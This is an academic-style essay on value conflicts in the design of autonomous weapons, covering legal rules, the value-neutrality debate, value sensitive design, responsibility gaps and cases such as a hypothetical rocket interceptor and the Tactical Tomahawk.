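# Value Conflicts in the Design of Autonomous Weapons

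## How a weapon's design favours some values over others

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and many states use similar wording. The weapon's sensors detect heat, shape, speed or some other signal, and it applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the definition, as do some of the defensive systems that ships and vehicles carry against incoming missiles. The definition excludes drones that only steer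 themselves and software that suggests targets to an officer.

The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. A soldier with a rifle can weigh the risk to bystanders at the moment of firing, but with an autonomous weapon the designers, and later the commander who activates it, must do much of that weighing in advance. The designers choose the sensors, how closely an object must match a target description before the weapon fires, and whether anyone can stop it. These choices affect how well the weapon protects people, whether anyone can be held responsible for a mistake, and how much of the decision to strike is left to humans.

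Philosophers and engineers discuss such choices in terms of values. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) defines a value as what a person or group considers important in life. Its examples include friendship and morning tea, though writers on design mostly concentrate on values with moral weight. The "autonomy" in lists of values belongs to people, whereas "autonomous" in "autonomous weapon" describes a machine that works without human intervention, which is not a moral value.

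### What the law already settles

Designers can weigh values only within the limits set by the law of war. Under the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may attack only the combatants and military objectives. The rule also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

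Neither rule sets a numerical threshold, and the ICRC doubts that anyone could code them into a target profile. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may produce similar sensor readings. The same lorry may carry troops in the morning and fleeing families in the afternoon. The risk of error therefore depends heavily on the type of target. A profile based on a military submarine's sonar signature is much less likely to match a merchant ship than a profile for lorries is to match the wrong lorry.

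Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal judgement. A commander would then have to be sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while active, would be lawful. Nobody can do that for a weapon that roams freely, so the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those aimed at people and those whose effects users cannot predict, and limit the rest by target type, area, duration and situation.

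No such treaty exists. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at a UN review conference in Geneva in November 2026, and that governments agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Existing law still applies, but several quite different designs can comply with it, and the people who commission and build the weapon choose among them.

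### Are weapons neutral tools?

Some philosophers would reject the idea that this choice puts values into the weapon. They see a weapon as a tool, neither good nor bad, and think only what people do with it deserves moral judgement. Pitt (2014) gives the main defence of this "value-neutrality thesis" in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in two premises. The first is that if artefacts carry values in any interesting sense, it must be possible to identify those values by examining the artefacts. The second is that this is not possible. The conclusion is that artefacts carry no values, or carry them only in a trivial sense.

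Pitt's test case is a set of low road bridges on Long Island. In a famous and much disputed account, the planner Robert Moses ordered them built low so that buses, and the Black New Yorkers who relied on buses, could not reach the beaches. Pitt imagines a blueprint of one of these bridges and asks the reader to point to the value in it. The blueprint gives one number for the clearance and another for the depth of the roadbed, and it is unclear why one should be a value and the other just a measurement.

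Miller objects that a value can be present without everyone being able to detect it, and that design documents sometimes state the intended values outright. Under Miller's own test, an artefact embodies the value in a value-laden function if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well and those features have no other reasonable justification.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with the conclusion but finds Miller's case against both premises unconvincing, and argues for it differently. Pitt's challenge works only if a bridge is just bricks and pavement. But people make artefacts to do a job, and nobody can describe an artefact properly without mentioning that job. Historians and sociologists find out what things are for through empirical work, and once they know that a sea dike exists to keep people from drowning, they can easily identify the value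 of safety in it. This sort of answer seems to me right for weapons too. A purely physical description of a veto button would include its plastic and wiring but omit that it lets a person stop an attack.

Weapons also provide examples that do not depend on anyone's secret intentions. *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, 2023) compares two kinds of safety catch. On many rifles, the safety is a position on the lever that selects the mode of fire, so the user has to move the lever before shooting. Other firearms build the safety into the trigger. This still protects the user and bystanders from accidental shots, but it removes the delay of moving a lever, and so may leave the person being aimed at with less protection. Allchin, in *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'*, makes a related point against Pitt. Despite the slogan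 that people, not guns, kill people, a gun whose trigger needs adult-sized hands is harder for a child to kill with.

Error thresholds also favour some values over others, though less visibly. Suppose a defensive system estimates the probability *p* that an approaching object is a hostile rocket rather than something harmless, such as a civilian aircraft. Let *F* be the harm of shooting down something harmless and *M* the harm of letting a rocket through, and assume for simplicity that every shot hits. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from firing and *pM* from holding fire, so firing does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If destroying the aircraft is nine times as bad as letting the rocket through, the threshold rises to nine tenths. Sensors can help to estimate *p* but cannot measure *F* or *M*,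 so somebody has to decide how bad each error is. The calculation also assumes that both harms can be measured on one scale.

Pitt replies to this kind of example that everyone who acts on uncertain evidence weighs one error against another, as engineers do. On his view, "technology is value-laden" then means only that human decisions are. Miller answers that values built into a material object last longer than ordinary decisions do, because the object outlives its designers, is expensive to replace, and may have later users who don't know why it works as it does. In 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with computers from the 1970s. Similarly, a threshold that a contractor chose under one set of political assumptions can still determine when a weapon fires long after those assumptions have gone.

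Pitt's side also raises a moral worry that talk of values in machines lets people blame the machine. Miller points out that people can also use claims of neutrality to avoid blame, as when arms dealers cite it to disown what their products do. In any case, saying that a design favours someone does not excuse the person who chose the design.

Heyndels states the thesis in its strong form, that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values, so a single clear counterexample would refute it. That would not show that every weapon is value-laden, or how value-laden any weapon is. But a designer does not need to wait for this metaphysical dispute to be resolved. Even on Pitt's account, somebody weighed the possible errors before the weapon went into service, and with an autonomous weapon no user looks at the particular target and weighs them again.

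### Three versions of an interceptor

In a hypothetical case, designers are considering three versions of a system that protects a town by shooting down incoming rockets. The versions differ only in the role a human plays.

In design A, the system detects an approaching object, shows it to an operator, and fires only if the operator approves that engagement. In design B, the system signals that it is about to fire and does so unless the operator vetoes the shot. In design C, a commander sets limits beforehand on the place, period and type of target, and the system fires on its own within those limits.

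Only designs B and C are autonomous weapons under the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), because in design A a human acts before every shot. Design B resembles defensive systems that armed forces have used for years, in which an operator watches and can cancel or suspend an attack. Design C relies on the kind of limits the ICRC recommends, but the ICRC would also want effective supervision and a way to switch the system off.

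The difference between Designs A and B matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because of confusion or because four alarms have gone off at once. Design A then doesn't fire, so the town bears the risk, while Design B fires and shifts the risk to anyone in the air whom the system has mistaken for a rocket. Someone has to choose the default, and neither option is neutral about who bears the risk.

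Design C moves the human decision earlier. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. That is a reason to prefer A, or perhaps B. But the attacker sets the speed of the rockets, so the defender may not be able to operate at human speed.

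### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is a method for making choices like these openly rather than by habit. Batya Friedman and others developed it from the 1990s onwards, at first for computer systems. It rests on an "interactional" view of technology, which holds that a thing's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, while its actual use still depends on people's goals. A screwdriver, for example, is good for turning screws and can be used as a poker, but works poorly as a pillow. Designers using the method go back and forth among conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

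The conceptual investigation begins by identifying the people the technology affects. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else who feels its effects, and designers often forget them. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, which were designed for doctors, hospitals and insurers with too little thought for patients' privacy. For the interceptor, the direct stakeholders are the operators and commanders. The indirect stakeholders include the townspeople, the passengers on a passing airliner and the families living where the debris comes down. Because almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues advise giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat.

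For each group, the designers list benefits and harms and then ask which values these involve. To help with this, Friedman and colleagues list thirteen values that often matter in computer systems. Some belong mainly to the individual: autonomy, privacy, identity, calmness, informed consent and the ownership of property. Trust, courtesy, accountability and freedom from bias concern dealings between people. The rest are human welfare, environmental sustainability and "universal usability", meaning that everyone can use the technology successfully. Human welfare, accountability and autonomy apply to weapons fairly easily, although the list was clearly not written for them and Friedman and colleagues call it incomplete. The designers then work out what each value means in their case, drawing on philosophical work where there is any.

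In empirical investigations, designers interview people, survey them or watch them work to learn how they understand and rank the values, and whether they act as they say they do. For autonomous weapons, Verdiesen and colleagues surveyed Dutch military personnel and civilians and reported blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety as important values. Boshuijzen-van Burken observes that several of these are factors related to values rather than values themselves. Anxiety, for example, is hardly something a designer would want to promote. Survey answers therefore need conceptual work before they can guide a design.

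In technical investigations, designers examine how existing mechanisms help or hinder a value, or they devise new ones. An early project on web browsers shows how the parts of the method work together. Friedman and colleagues wanted browsers to support informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. They first worked out what consent requires, including disclosure, comprehension and a real chance to refuse. They then checked how well two leading browsers had met these requirements between 1995 and 1999, and found that both still accepted all cookies by default. Next they built new controls into a third browser and tried them on users. After the trials, they added minimal distraction to their criteria, because people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them. An operator who has to approve one interception after another may respond in a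 similar way, so design A may not guarantee a considered human decision.

Value sensitive design has weaknesses, and some are worse for weapons. Boshuijzen-van Burken notes that weapons design is often classified, which makes it hard to consult outsiders, and that most published work on the method stops before the technical step. A deeper problem, which she raises drawing on Jacobs and Huldtgren, is that without an explicit ethical commitment the method cannot tell a genuine moral value from a mere preference, and a majority of stakeholders may get its way at a minority's expense. The method's website, *About VSD*, at least separates the designers' values, the values the technology explicitly supports, and the stakeholders' values. A defence ministry that keeps these apart can see when it has passed off its own priorities as the public's, but it still has to decide what to do when the values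 favour different designs.

### What counts as a value conflict

The philosopher of engineering Ibo van de Poel gives three conditions for a value conflict:

- There is a choice between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to it.
- The option that is best by one of these values is not the option that is best by another.
- No value trumps all the others. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large.

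The last two conditions exclude the easy cases. If design C were best by every value, the designers could build it. If protecting people trumped everything else, they could rank the designs by protection alone and use the other values to break ties. The designers face a value conflict if C stops the most rockets when many arrive together, A leaves the most to human decision, and neither value trumps the other.

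This is not yet a moral dilemma. In Bernard Williams's formulation, an agent in a dilemma ought to do *a*, ought to do *b*, and cannot do both. In a value conflict, *a* is merely best by one value and *b* by another. It becomes a dilemma only if the designers *ought* to choose each option because it is best by one value. That is doubtful, because what someone ought to do normally depends on everything relevant to the choice, and a single value settles it only if it trumps the rest. It also assumes a duty to choose whatever yields the most value, which many moral theories deny. A dilemma could still arise if, for example, the designers had promised the town a system that never waits for an operator and had promised the aviation authority that the system would never fire without one. They would then have two obligations and be unable to meet both.

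A value conflict also differs from a disagreement between stakeholders. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, observe that values can come into tension within one person as well as between people, groups or nations. A single engineer who cares about both protection and human decision can be torn between C and A. People can also disagree over a design while appealing to the same value. The townspeople may favour C for the sake of safety, and the airline may favour A for the same reason. Taken literally, van de Poel's conditions do not cover that case, or the case of the trigger safety, because each involves only one value. The question there is whose safety counts, and for how much. One could call "safety of the town" and "safety of passengers" two values and so classify the dispute as a value conflict, but that hides the fact that it is about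 how to share out risk.

Finally, some tensions last only until someone finds a better design. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat conflicting values as constraints on the range of possible designs before treating them as an either/or choice, though they admit that supporting one value sometimes directly hinders another. Suppose earlier warning gave the operator of design A enough time to judge every rocket, so that A stopped as many as C. Then A would be at least as good as C for protection and still better for human decision, so the two values would no longer conflict. The conflict might return if the attackers acquired faster rockets. Whether values conflict depends partly on which designs are feasible at the time, so a claim that protection and human control are at odds in a weapon is incomplete unless its author specifies which designs were compared.

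## What human welfare, accountability and autonomy mean in a weapon

Whether two values favour different designs depends on what the values mean. Human welfare, accountability and autonomy come up most in arguments about autonomous weapons, and people often use all three terms loosely. A ministry may say a weapon protects human welfare when it protects only the ministry's own soldiers. A manufacturer may call a weapon accountable just because it keeps good records. "Autonomy" causes the most confusion, because giving a machine more autonomy may leave a person with less.

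### Human welfare

Friedman and colleagues use "human welfare" to mean people's physical, material and psychological well-being. For a weapon, this mainly concerns deaths and injuries, but it also includes ruined homes and fear. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, ran randomised experiments with Dutch military personnel and with civilians, using a story in which a vehicle drives at high speed towards a supply convoy. Both groups were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about drones with human operators. Neither sample was representative, so the results don't show how common this fear is, but they give designers a reason to count fear among the harms.

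The definition leaves open whose well-being counts. A weapon exists to harm some people, so its designers cannot simply minimise harm to everyone. On the traditional view, soldiers on either side lose their right not to be attacked just by being combatants, and regain it if they surrender or are badly wounded. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that some philosophers now reject this view and hold that soldiers fighting for a just cause keep the right. If these philosophers are correct, using a weapon that never hits a civilian may still wrong most of the people it kills. Even strong defenders of autonomous weapons give some weight to the welfare of enemy soldiers. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, wants wars to cause as little unnecessary suffering among combatants as possible, as well as few civilian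 casualties.

Removing the crew from a vehicle is a hard case for this value. It plainly helps the army's own soldiers, who no longer risk their lives. Civilians on the other side may object that the army has bought this safety by shifting risk onto them. Simpson and Müller assess the objection with a set of imaginary public policies, two of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman. A population of 20 million faces some danger, and the government can reduce it in different ways:

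| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe than before. Many people object to this because nobody could justify the policy to one of those million people. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G. They hold that an army may use the weapons only if an enemy civilian's risk of unjust death is lower than it would be from an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows. They reject the view that an army may raise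 the risk to enemy civilians in order to lower it for its own soldiers.

This test must use the total risk to civilians over the war, because the risk per strike can make a weapon look safer than it is. If each strike is half as likely to kill a civilian, but commanders order three times as many because no crew is in danger, the civilians' risk rises by half. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites a study of three face-recognition programs that were all much more accurate on men than on women and generally better with lighter skin. Boshuijzen-van Burken mentions Zoom's virtual backgrounds, which hid some darker-skinned users entirely because the software failed to separate their faces from the room behind them. A targeting system with similar faults could, like policy F, lower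 the average risk to civilians while raising it for one ethnic group. A tester who reported a single accuracy figure would miss this.

Some features protect one army's soldiers by putting the other's at greater risk. Suppose a weapon waits briefly before firing on a soldier, to check whether the soldier is surrendering. The delay protects enemies who are surrendering, but it gives those who are not more time to shoot at the weapon's own side. Heller thinks machines could eventually recognise surrender well, because soldiers surrender by visible acts such as raising their hands. Bo replies that many states still find it difficult to train systems to recognise it. Better recognition would allow a shorter delay, but designers would still have to decide how much extra risk their own troops should bear for the enemy's benefit.

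### Accountability

Accountability exists when an identifiable person or body has to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. People use the word for several different things:

- *Answerability*: someone owes an explanation, and others are entitled to demand it.
- *Moral responsibility*: someone had enough knowledge and control for praise or blame to be fair.
- *Legal liability*: the law attaches a penalty or a duty to compensate.
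- *Technical traceability*: investigators can reconstruct what the system did and which human decisions came before.

Someone can owe compensation for a harm without being to blame for it. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in some patients. If regulators rightly accept the drug as long as no more than one patient in a thousand hallucinates, a company that meets this standard may owe an affected patient compensation without deserving blame for selling the drug. Strict liability goes further and makes someone pay for every failure, whether or not anyone was at fault.

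A perfect log can likewise exist where nobody is to blame. Suppose that design C of the interceptor, which fires by itself within limits set by a commander, shoots down an airliner. The log contains every sensor reading, the error threshold, the name of the official who approved it and the moment the commander switched the system on. Investigators find that the engineers met the specification, the ministry tested the system properly and chose a defensible threshold, and the commander kept within the limits. The shootdown was one of the rare errors that everyone knew could happen. Traceability is complete, and the ministry can explain the deaths and compensate the families, but no one acted wrongly. Conversely, a commander who knowingly activates the system under a busy air route and then wipes the log is to blame even if nobody can prove it.

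A designer therefore needs to know which kind of accountability a weapon lacks. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on humans who work with swarms of machines, distinguishes four gaps. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, those involved may be unable to explain a decision, or public bodies may give citizens no explanation. The fourth is the "active responsibility gap", in which no human is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Logs help with explanations but do little about the active gap. Designers have to close that gap before the weapon goes into service by giving someone the information, time and duty to step in.

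*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems) proposes "imputed" accountability for cases when forensic work, politics and attempts to trace the killing to an individual all fail. The proposal rests on the idea that people are entitled to call other people to account for a killing. It could ensure that someone has to answer for the death, though being assigned accountability would not make that person guilty.

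### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Moral responsibility is the kind of accountability that philosophers have argued about most. A responsibility gap is a situation in which a harm has occurred and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias wrote about such gaps in 2004 in connection with machines that learn, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow turned the idea into an argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the direction of an advanced artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no malfunction or confusion about orders. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial here. His argument runs as follows:

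1. An army can fight justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander who sends it into battle is not responsible either.
4. Nor is the machine.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow gives several reasons for requiring a responsible person. He argues that killing people when nobody will take responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. There must also be people to whom the rules of war apply, and without prosecutions armies would have less reason to obey those rules. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault. A weapon violates the requirement only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines violate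 it.

The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they didn't predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility if the autonomous weapon is merely unpredictable. Sparrow accepts that the commander is responsible in that case, just as an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it does, so punishing the commander would mean punishing someone for another agent's decision.

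Sparrow thinks that a machine, like any agent, can be responsible only if others can punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. A machine that could suffer in a way that moved us would be a moral person. Sending it to die would be as serious as sending a soldier, so the army would lose its reason for building it. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to fully control them but are too immature to bear the blame.

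### Commanders who knowingly accept the risk

Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who lets a learner drive off alone is negligent *because* the learner is not yet competent. In the same way, a machine's partial competence does not excuse the people who send it to war.

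*The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies similar reasoning to Sparrow's commander, who could have chosen not to activate the weapon and could foresee that a machine acting by itself might make mistakes. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, also holds that in almost every case some human is responsible for the decision to deploy and its consequences.

A defender of Sparrow can answer that the commander controlled whether the weapon was active but not whom it attacked. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the usual conditions for blame: the person decided freely, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. A commander who knows that one strike in a thousand will go wrong can foresee that errors will happen, but not which strikes they will affect. Whether that is enough for blame depends on whether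 the risk was reasonable. If it was reckless, the commander is to blame for the deaths and there is no responsibility gap, but if it was reasonable, it is hard to see what the commander did wrong.

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may therefore be nobody's fault. They borrow the term "tolerance level" from engineering and use it for how reliable a system morally ought to be. If a sound bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to strengthen it could have done more good elsewhere. Similarly, if morality permitted a weapon that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller would still blame officials who failed to regulate the weapon, engineers who built it below the standard and commanders who used it outside its limits.

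This seems to me a better account than Sparrow's of weapons that malfunction at a known rate. On this account, whoever sets the tolerance level makes the hard moral choice, so a design process that does not identify that person does not show who made the most important decision.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard suggest instead that an army could use an autonomous weapon only if some human had accepted responsibility for its actions beforehand, including those nobody could foresee. In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) criticises this proposal in light of how military institutions work. One obvious worry is that an officer who accepts responsibility under pressure from a superior has not accepted it freely.

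### Shared responsibility

Sparrow considers his candidates one at a time, but people may be jointly responsible for what none of them did alone. The philosopher Seumas Miller (not the Miller who wrote on value-neutrality) develops this reply in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from a drone's video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the killing. Miller adds that armed forces can close responsibility gaps by redesigning jobs to give particular people particular duties. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues more bluntly that institutions create any accountability gap through deliberate or negligent choices, and that the technology does not make it inevitable.

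Seumas Miller's definition of joint action requires people to share an aim that each has because the others have it too. The analysts and the operator meet this condition, but someone who labelled training images years earlier, without knowing who the customer was, does not. Miller can still hold designers and manufacturers responsible if they knew of the danger, but with many contributors it may be hard to find anyone who knew enough.

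Bo thinks this already happens in ordinary air strikes. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how everyone involved can pass the blame on. In their account, the person who prepares the target file feels pushed by the commander to give a low casualty estimate, and the commander trusts the file. Programmers and data labellers add to the number of people who can pass on the blame. An army could assign the duties clearly, as the institutional reply requires, but people who benefit from vagueness may not want it to.

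Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists three conditions: the two must be in a superior-subordinate relationship, the superior must have known or should have known of the crimes, and the superior must have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or repress them. A weapon is not a subordinate in the ordinary sense. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want courts to recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators".

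That would help with the first condition, but knowledge would remain a problem. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must take responsibility for targets recommended by AI systems they did not build and cannot fully audit. A court could hold such a commander liable by lowering the standard of knowledge, but that would not settle whether the commander deserved blame.

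### Punishing the machine

Few people have argued that the machine itself is responsible, though The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the possibility seriously. Seumas Miller rejects it because robots lack consciousness and intentions, and criminal guilt requires a guilty mind. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument presupposes something incoherent. The argument is most vulnerable where it requires a machine independent enough to excuse its commander but incapable of guilt itself. Child soldiers show that such agents can exist, but it is much less clear whether a machine could be one, and the commander would still be responsible for arming it.

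### Gaps that already exist

Kevin Jon Heller accepts that autonomous weapons may cause some deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible, but argues that this already happens in war. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or a soldier attacks a civilian vehicle honestly believing it is a tank, nobody has committed a crime. In his view, accountability gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that exist when states use human soldiers.

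Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but denies that anyone should accept it as inevitable. She also doubts that the two gaps can be compared, because armies lack good statistics on human targeting errors, and in practice people and machines produce errors together. Programmers choose what counts as a target, and the system's output then shapes what officers believe. She thinks criminal law will have to change so that courts look less at whether people intended to attack civilians and more at whether they ignored foreseeable risks or failed to supervise. When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

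In his response, Heller argues that human soldiers are also unpredictable and that no training can expose them to a realistic fear of death. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers do, and would require a state to prove this before using it. If the weapon then killed fewer civilians, he would see no moral objection to it.

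The dispute depends on why someone should be responsible. Heller is right to compare outcomes if the reason is to deter crimes and save lives, but if it is respect for the dead, fewer deaths do not fully answer the complaint. Sparrow also excuses genuine accidents, however, so he needs a reason to treat a machine's errors differently. He has one in his own example, because the aircraft recognised the surrender and attacked anyway. A weapon that mistakes a lorry for a tank is much more like Heller's soldier. The gap argument is therefore strong only against weapons that make decisions in some demanding sense, which few people have in mind when they call a weapon "autonomous".

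### Machine autonomy and personal autonomy

Machine autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human intervention, is autonomy only in a loose sense. According to Verdiesen and colleagues, NATO advises against defining "autonomous systems" because machines cannot literally be autonomous. Sparrow uses "autonomous" literally, to describe an agent that acts from ends that are its own and that it has in some sense chosen.

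A landmine is highly autonomous in the engineers' sense, since it can lie in a field for years and explode without anyone's involvement, but it has no ends of its own. Simpson and Müller suggest that a machine's autonomy begins to threaten human responsibility only when the machine can choose its ends. An automatic lift does a lot of computing but never chooses its ends. Sparrow acknowledges that the autonomous weapons of his day raised no more difficulty than artillery. Applying his argument to *every* weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself changes the meaning of "autonomous" partway through.

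Designers list personal autonomy as a value, meaning a person's ability to decide and act on their own reasons. Medical ethicists define it similarly, as acting intentionally and without controlling influences that would undermine a voluntary act. More machine autonomy can reduce or support personal autonomy, depending on whose one considers.

Limiting what a machine does alone does not necessarily let its operator decide more freely, as Bo's discussion of Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets, shows. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a human had to authorise each strike. But the operators made few real decisions. One source told *+972 Magazine* that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male.

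In other cases, greater machine autonomy gives the operator more freedom. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that patrols the ocean by itself and switches to remote human operation when, for example, it has to avoid a collision. Nobody has to watch empty water for weeks, so people can attend to the moments that call for judgement. The interceptor's operator might benefit in the same way if the system handled clear cases by itself and referred only the doubtful ones, provided that its designers had distinguished the two correctly.

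Devitt's main proposal is that commanders reason through their decisions beforehand and record the result in an "advance control directive", because careful reasoning cannot be sped up to match a missile. The idea is modelled on the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first study the weapon in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones. A machine that then acted alone within the directive would be carrying out the commander's considered decision, which might be better than one made in a few seconds.

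The medical comparison is limited because a patient's directive has authority over the patient's own body, while a commander's directive affects other people who have not agreed to it. The directive may show that the commander decided freely and carefully, but it gives the commander no extra right to decide. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns, and a directive cannot express a considered decision about situations its author never imagined.

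The people a weapon targets also have personal autonomy. In war they may have few choices left, but a soldier can still surrender and a civilian can move away from a military target. A design respects these choices only if they change what the weapon does. Bo notes that some targeting systems treat regularly changing one's phone number, combined with other signs, as evidence that a person is a combatant. Civilians who do not know this cannot choose to avoid suspicion. Giving such a system more machine autonomy would remove another person who might notice that it had mistaken a civilian for a combatant. However, a machine that reliably recognised surrender might leave a soldier more choice than a frightened human enemy would. Concern for the target's choices differs from the argument that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, which would apply even if the target had no choice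 to make. The passengers on the airliner above the interceptor have no such choice, so what its designers owe them rests on their welfare.

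## Conflicts in three weapon designs

The interceptor is imaginary, but armed forces have faced similar choices with real weapons. The US Navy added a human decision to a missile that had previously flown without one. The US Army relied on an air defence system that could fire before its crew understood what it was firing at. In Ukraine, some drones can complete an attack after their pilots have lost contact with them.

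### The Tactical Tomahawk

The Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile that the US Navy fires at targets on land. Older versions were "fire-and-forget", meaning that planners fixed the target beforehand and nobody could change it after launch. The designers of a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, could keep this arrangement or add a link that let an operator redirect the missile in flight, for example to an air-defence launcher whose position nobody knew until it started transmitting. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* points out that this ability required an entirely new system of human control, and that designers had no established users to learn from.

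In 2006 Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a case study that applied value sensitive design to the operator's interface. She wanted to give engineering students a way to bring ethics into technical work. She chose human welfare, accountability and informed consent from Friedman's list of values. She put human welfare first because she saw the health, safety and welfare of the public as an engineer's core concern. She connected this concern to the rules of distinction and proportionality for a weapon, which extends the engineer's "public" to civilians on the enemy's side. Informed consent is harder to apply, since nobody asks the people near a target for their consent. It makes most sense for the operator, who should understand the basis of a computer's recommendation before accepting it.

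Controlling a missile in flight can serve human welfare. An operator could destroy a launcher before it shot down a friendly aircraft, or divert the missile after learning that civilians had arrived at the target. But older versions required months of planning, as Cummings (2006) notes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, and commanders who can choose a new target within minutes may be tempted to skip that deliberation.

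Cummings also worried that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets people feel distant from their actions. One military planning tool offered help through a cheerful cartoon dog, and she thought such touches made lethal work feel like a video game. Her evidence for the buffer is indirect, because it comes from people who were not controlling weapons. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people were more willing to give what they believed were electric shocks when the victim was out of sight. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who tended to hold computers partly responsible for errors.

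These ideas about values made up the conceptual investigation. The technical investigation was about how much of the work to automate. Automation can find a workable plan faster than a person can, but it performs poorly in situations its programmers did not foresee. With less automation, operators stay involved and understand the situation better, but they have more to do. Cummings argues that efficiency should not be the main consideration when an interface can kill people.

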